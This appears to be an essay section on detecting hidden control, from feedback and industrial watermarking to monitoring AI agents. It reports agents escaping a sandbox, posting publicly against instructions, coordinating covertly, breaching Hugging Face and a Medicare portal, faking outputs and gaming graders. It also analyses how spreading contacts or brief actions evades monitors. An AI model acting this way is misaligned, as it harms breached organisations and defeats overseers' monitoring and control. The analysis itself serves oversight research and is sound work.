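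Feedback can greatly reduce how much a disturbance changes a system's output. *In vitro implementation of robust gene regulation* describes a synthetic gene circuit that researchers disturbed by adding more DNA four hours into the reaction. The circuit's output changed by less than about 1.1-fold with feedback and by about 2.7-fold without it.

*Living Control Systems* maintains that an observer can identify a controlled variable only by disturbing it. Amihood and Cohen's observer never acts on the system, but noise disturbs the system at every step, so the two works conflict less than they seem to.

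People can watch such disturbances and still miss the control. In *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017), viewers watched a video of two people holding pens in the loops of a knotted rubber band. One person moved their pen about, while the other had been told to keep the knot over a dot. None of the about 100 viewers in the first study worked out the instruction. Some thought the second person was drawing, and one saw two kangaroos boxing. In a later study, five of the 40 viewers told to watch the knot got it right, as did four of the 39 who watched the pen.

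The viewers had noticed the controller's movements instead of the thing that stayed still. A computer model programmed only to keep the knot in place reproduced the person's pen movements with a correlation of 0.98, so the video contained the information they had missed. Someone looking for a hidden controller in a society could make the same mistake by studying the most dramatic events and ignoring a quantity that has become strangely steady.

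A disturbance can disappear without a hidden controller. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom on its own, and a central bank responds to a rise in inflation as part of its job. The observer therefore has to know how strongly the system and its known controllers would normally respond. In a chaotic system, the observer also has to judge the result within the prediction horizon.

### Watermarks in industrial control

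Engineers use a secret version of this test to protect industrial plants. They need one because an attacker can fake sensor readings, as the Stuxnet worm did when it damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), the worm recorded 21 seconds of normal readings before each attack and replayed them in a loop, so operators in the control room saw nothing wrong while the centrifuges broke apart.

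Satchidanandan and Kumar's defence is to add a small random push, called a *watermark*, to every command. Everyone may know how large the pushes usually are, but only the actuator knows their actual values. Honest readings must contain the effects of these pushes. The defender predicts each reading from the previous one and the known command, and makes two checks:

1. After subtracting the effect of the secret push, the residual should vary exactly as much as the plant's natural noise.
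2. Without that subtraction, it should vary as much as the noise and the watermark together.

Suppose the watermark's effect and the noise each have a variance of 1. A false sensor that simulates the plant can produce readings with the right total variance of 2, which pass the second check. But it has no access to the current pushes, so subtracting the watermark's effect from its readings leaves a variance of 3 instead of 1, and they fail the first check. Perfectly smooth readings would pass the first check, because the subtraction leaves a variance of 1, but they fail the second because their total variance is 0 instead of 2.

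Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if a sensor's reports pass both checks over unlimited time, the average power of any distortion the sensor adds is zero. The proof assumes a linear plant, a known model and an honest actuator. When the observation time is limited, the defender can use ordinary statistical tests and choose an acceptable false alarm rate.

Candido and Hutchinson use the same idea to check who is steering a remote-controlled machine, which is closer to detecting a takeover. The trusted operator adds random perturbations to the control signal. If they appear in the machine's movements, the operator is still in control.

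A stronger watermark makes detection easier but control worse. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes choosing the strength that gives the best chance of detection within a fixed loss of performance. In a simulation in *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024), a watermark of random pushes made performance 32% worse, while one that varied the timing of the feedback made it only 10% worse and gave slightly better detection.

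Researchers have also tried watermarks on real equipment. *Time Constant* (2024) reports tests on a water-treatment testbed, with delays of 5 and 35 seconds in operating a motorised valve. In *DynaMark* (2025), Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues trained a system that keeps the watermark weak until it detects signs of an attack. It quickly detected replayed readings both on a physical motor and in simulations. They note that most earlier methods assume a linear plant whose behaviour doesn't change, but real machine tools often don't fit this assumption. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermarks to nonlinear plants, but tests them only in simulation.

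In all these cases the defender already operates the plant. An overseer who wanted to watermark an economy would have to make secret random changes to something like taxes or interest rates, and the public would bear the cost.

### What the observer must have

All these tests require a model of the uncontrolled system, clean data and enough time. All three are often available in a factory, but for an economy or public opinion, the model is the weakest of the three.

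Central banks, regulators and large companies are always steering parts of a modern economy, so an observer has no unsteered economy for comparison and must detect a new controller among the existing ones. The economy's rules also change as people learn. Biologists have similar trouble with much smaller systems. *Reliability of UPO based control strategies in biological systems* (2015) describes biological recordings as short, noisy and changing over time, and concludes that existing tools could hardly reveal the underlying dynamics even of a slice of epileptic brain tissue.

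Bad data can mislead an observer who has a good model of the system. In a simulation of a fighter aircraft in *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), the sensor readings stayed close to zero while the aircraft's true state became unstable. Gallo, Anand and colleagues explain in *Switching Multiplicative Watermark Design Against Covert Attacks* (2025) that passive monitoring cannot detect an attacker who knows the system fully and can alter both commands and readings. An AI that managed a company's accounts or answered opinion polls could corrupt the data in a similar way.

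Even an honest poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. To detect a one-point shift with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5% each, an observer would need about 27 such polls, even if they knew exactly what opinion would otherwise have been and nothing else changed it. In practice opinion changes for many other reasons, and nobody can distinguish their effects from those of a hidden influence of that size by looking at the totals.

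Steering is hard to detect in rare events because it takes so long to collect enough cases. The 265 cases needed to notice a shift from 50% to 60% would take 66 years of quarterly economic figures, and the economy would change greatly in that time. Financial markets produce data much faster, so an observer has a better chance there, especially if somebody is holding a price steady. For example, anyone can tell from the exchange rate alone when a central bank fixes its currency to the dollar.

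A single election is close to the opposite extreme. Suppose a candidate would have a 50% chance of winning if nobody interfered, and an AI raises that chance to 90%. An observer who knows only who won, and raises the alarm whenever that candidate wins, will be wrong in half of the elections that nobody steered and will miss one steered election in ten. No test based only on the winner can do better, so the observer would need traces of the steering itself, such as messages or payments.

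## What an AI's own measurements and actions can reveal to its overseers

An AI that steers part of the world has to take in data, decide what to do and act. If it runs as many copies, they may also have to coordinate. All of this happens on computers and networks that belong to somebody, so even if an overseer can't tell from an election result whether an AI steered it, they may still find signs of steering in the records of the AI's activity.

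### Who could see each part of the loop

| Part of the loop | Who could log it | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | The websites and data services the AI reads, and the company that runs the AI | Research, following the news, checking prices |
| Computation | The company that runs the AI and, less fully, its cloud provider | Any long task |
| Messages between copies | Whoever runs the service that carries them | Agents sharing an assigned job |
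| Outgoing actions | The people, banks, websites and companies that receive them | Marketing, trading, customer service, software work |

Reading public data is the hardest part to recognise. A website can log which pages a visitor opened, but not why. Millions of people and programs follow share prices, so an AI that does the same doesn't stand out. If it reads a search engine's stored copy of a page, the original website has no record of the visit. The agent that broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026 began with an everyday assignment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), it was looking for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, so its first searches probably looked like any researcher's.

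The company that runs an AI can see the most, because it can often read the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. Two agents may look up the same price for different reasons, and this text may be the only record of those reasons. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, the agents reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive automated graders. A cloud provider that only rents out the computers can usually see how busy they are, but not the model's reasoning.

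A long connection is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI considers working persistently for long periods crucial for complex tasks, and it runs long sessions of its own. Its separate account of such models describes an internal test in which a model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The model then posted its results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although its instructions were to post them only to an internal channel. The length of the session would not have alerted an overseer, because an hour's work is unremarkable for such a model. The signs of trouble were the search for a way past the sandbox's restrictions and the public post.

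Whether messages between copies look suspicious depends on the rules. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official tool, so messages sent that way are normal. In the July tests, it meant every agent to work alone, so even a single message between agents was a sign that something was wrong. An overseer can make an ambiguous record into clear evidence of a problem by forbidding an activity that is easy to log.

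An AI's outgoing actions always reach somebody, but different actions usually reach different people. If a bank sees a payment and an official sees an email, neither has a reason to connect the payment with the email.

### How weak signs add up

Suppose an automatic monitor flags 0.5% of ordinary contacts and 1% of the contacts in a covert campaign, where a contact is one message, query or payment. A single flag means very little. The overseer can count the flags in a long series of contacts and raise the alarm when the count reaches some threshold:

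| Contacts | Expected flags, ordinary | Expected flags, covert | Alarm at | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 flags | 19% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 8 flags | 13% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 15 | 30 | 22 flags | 5% | 5% |

Each flag doubles the odds that the series is covert, and each contact without a flag lowers them by about half a percent. Three flags in 300 contacts therefore make the odds only 1.8 times as high, but 30 flags in 3,000 make them about 340 times as high.

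The need for feedback helps the overseer, because an AI that has to keep correcting its course keeps adding to the series. How much it helps depends on how many things the AI is steering. An AI that needs one contact a week to steer one official would take 58 years to make 3,000 contacts, but one that had to contact a thousand voters every week would make that many in three weeks.

The count works only if the overseer knows which contacts belong together. If the AI spreads its 3,000 contacts over 100 accounts, each account makes 30, and 74% of the accounts never receive a flag. Among ordinary accounts with 30 contacts, 86% never receive one, so the overseer can learn almost nothing from a single account. Adding up the flags from all accounts doesn't help either. The campaign would add 30 flags to the roughly 50,000 raised by ten million ordinary contacts, and chance alone typically moves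 that total by more than 200.

An overseer could link the accounts by a shared payment card, the same computers, similar wording or a common target. The link has to come from something other than the flags, because an overseer who tries thousands of groupings and picks the one with the most flags will always find a group that looks suspicious.

Even a well-linked series can mislead when covert campaigns are rare. If one series in 10,000 is covert, a series with 30 flags in 3,000 contacts has only about a 3% chance of being covert. That chance would reach 95% after about 6,300 contacts with 63 flags.

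This calculation also assumes that all innocent users trigger the monitor equally often. Suppose instead that one innocent user in a hundred is, say, a security researcher or a crime novelist, whose work triggers it 1% of the time. Such users would outnumber the covert campaigns by a hundred to one. The overseer could not tell the two apart by counting flags, however long the series, and would have to read the flagged contacts.

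### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an improvised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

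METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, describes "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. The agents needed this feedback because they didn't know the scoring, not because they were steering a chaotic system, so the incident isn't evidence about chaos. It does show whether a long series of measurements and actions leaves traces, and whether anyone reads them.

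| Date | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in a test | Staff decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An alert led staff to a compromised internal service, which had stopped working the night before | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
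| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in | It announced the break-in without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Sustained activity led to detection at least twice. On 4 July the agents used the internal service so heavily that it broke down, and staff who came to repair it found that agents had taken control of it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system raised the alarm by connecting separate warning signs. This happened at most five days after the agents first got in on 11 July.

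OpenAI took much longer to understand what it had observed, and connected its agents to the break-in only about eight weeks after the first observation in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights that staff let the test run on 27 June, although they already knew about the message board. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant.

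Neither company could have put the whole story together from its own records. Hugging Face had a log of the attack, while OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and the connection became clear when the two companies compared what they had found.

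More activity makes a campaign easier to notice but also harder to investigate. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". Hugging Face also used AI, which let it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run itself.

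Investigators also have to consider whether the records are genuine. In more than 7% of METR's transcripts, agents faked the output of some of their own commands. These were small, obvious trials, and Greenblatt reports no case in which agents changed the original records behind the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. An AI hiding from its overseers would presumably send fewer messages and avoid breaking the service that carried them, so the dates above are a poor guide to how quickly anyone would find it.

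### The June breach in Australia

In the Australian breach, an internal OpenAI agent briefly got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, at around four or five in the morning on 19 June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had looked at patients' records or set up lasting access.

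Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI discovered the breach itself while reviewing billions of its models' earlier runs, a review prompted by the July incident. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the breach from OpenAI, which emailed a public inbox for security tips on 10 September, four weeks after documenting the incident. The agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised on 29 September for the breach and for its response, calling the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

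OpenAI found this agent because the company had kept its records and a much more conspicuous incident had given it a reason to search them. The agent had not given itself away through sustained activity. That fits the idea that brief actions are harder to notice than long campaigns, but two cases can't establish it. Both cases were also eventually discovered, so we can't tell from them how many others remain undiscovered.

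Old records can reveal a campaign that is still going on and help overseers stop it. But if an act is over within an hour, discovering it eight weeks later can only help them repair the damage and prevent another.

### Better monitoring of models that are harder to test

After July, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the reasoning and actions of every model connected to tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a system that checks the model's internal activity at every token it produces (a word or part of a word). The system passes anything worrying to automated investigators, which look at the whole sequence of events. This should help link the steps of one task. Linking separate tasks is harder, and OpenAI is drawing up rules for escalating cases where agents coordinate across runs without permission.

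OpenAI also changed its rules for staff. It now aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Such a rule would probably have stopped the test of 27 June. But every false alarm that staff can't quickly explain interrupts legitimate work, so the rule is practical only if such alarms are fairly rare.

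OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made that judgement after the breach, when it knew exactly what to look for. The alert in June also came in time, but nobody stopped the test.

The UK government's AI Security Institute expects AI systems to become harder to oversee. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the institute's *Loss of Oversight* about auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, points out that all three matter more as AI systems take on longer tasks with less supervision.

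In December 2026, the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, so its results are a less reliable guide to what it will do in real use.

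This also weakens the method of counting flags. The obvious way for an overseer to estimate the 1% figure for covert contacts is to run a test in which a model misbehaves under observation. If covert contacts triggered the monitor only 0.6% of the time when the model didn't suspect a test, the overseer would need about 60,000 linked contacts instead of 3,000 to keep both error rates near 5%.

### Cutting the loop

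An overseer can stop an AI from steering a chaotic system without finding the AI, by cutting off either its measurements or its means of acting. If the steering depends on feedback, the AI then loses control within the prediction horizon. An AI that loses only its measurements can still cause disruption by acting blindly.

The cut has to last longer than the horizon. In the earlier example of the logistic map, a controller with a measurement error of 10⁻⁶ could lose its connection for 13 steps and then resume control. After a longer break, it would typically have to wait about a hundred steps for the map to come near the target again. Similarly, switching an AI off every night would not disrupt its control of a system that it needed to correct only once a week. For weather, a cut of about two weeks should be enough, but nobody knows how long it would have to be for a market or for public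 opinion.

A long enough cut frees the system from control but doesn't return it to the state it would otherwise have reached. In a chaotic system, nobody can work out what that state would have been.

OpenAI described two relevant measures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, which keeps the loop open even when nobody suspects a problem. OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but someone has to give the order first. If staff took all the time that OpenAI's targets allow for notification and decision, the whole process would take about an hour.

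An hour would probably have been fast enough in July, because the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrative control over several clusters of its computers. The decision came too late. OpenAI didn't block the test completely until 23 days after the alert of 27 June.

Cutting the loop doesn't remove what a model has learned or what earlier agents have stored. OpenAI had already cut it once, on 5 July, by taking the compromised service offline. The agents' first attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed, but by 8 July they had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the old board was in use, and found that training had reinforced the habit of communicating through improvised channels. On 19 July, agents in another test regained administrator access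 with material that earlier agents had left behind.

Cutting the AI off also comes too late if it has already done something irreversible or set up other controllers to act for it. A halt order stops only the jobs that OpenAI's system controls, so it wouldn't stop a copy running on someone else's computers. If the AI acts through people, they may keep following its last instructions.

Disconnecting a model from the internet is also easier during training, because it has no customers then. Deployed agents need their connections to do their work, and the more an organisation relies on them, the more harm a long disconnection does. A hospital that had handed its staffing and supplies to an AI could hardly disconnect it for two weeks on the chance that it was steering something, unless the hospital had kept people or a separate system able to take over the work.
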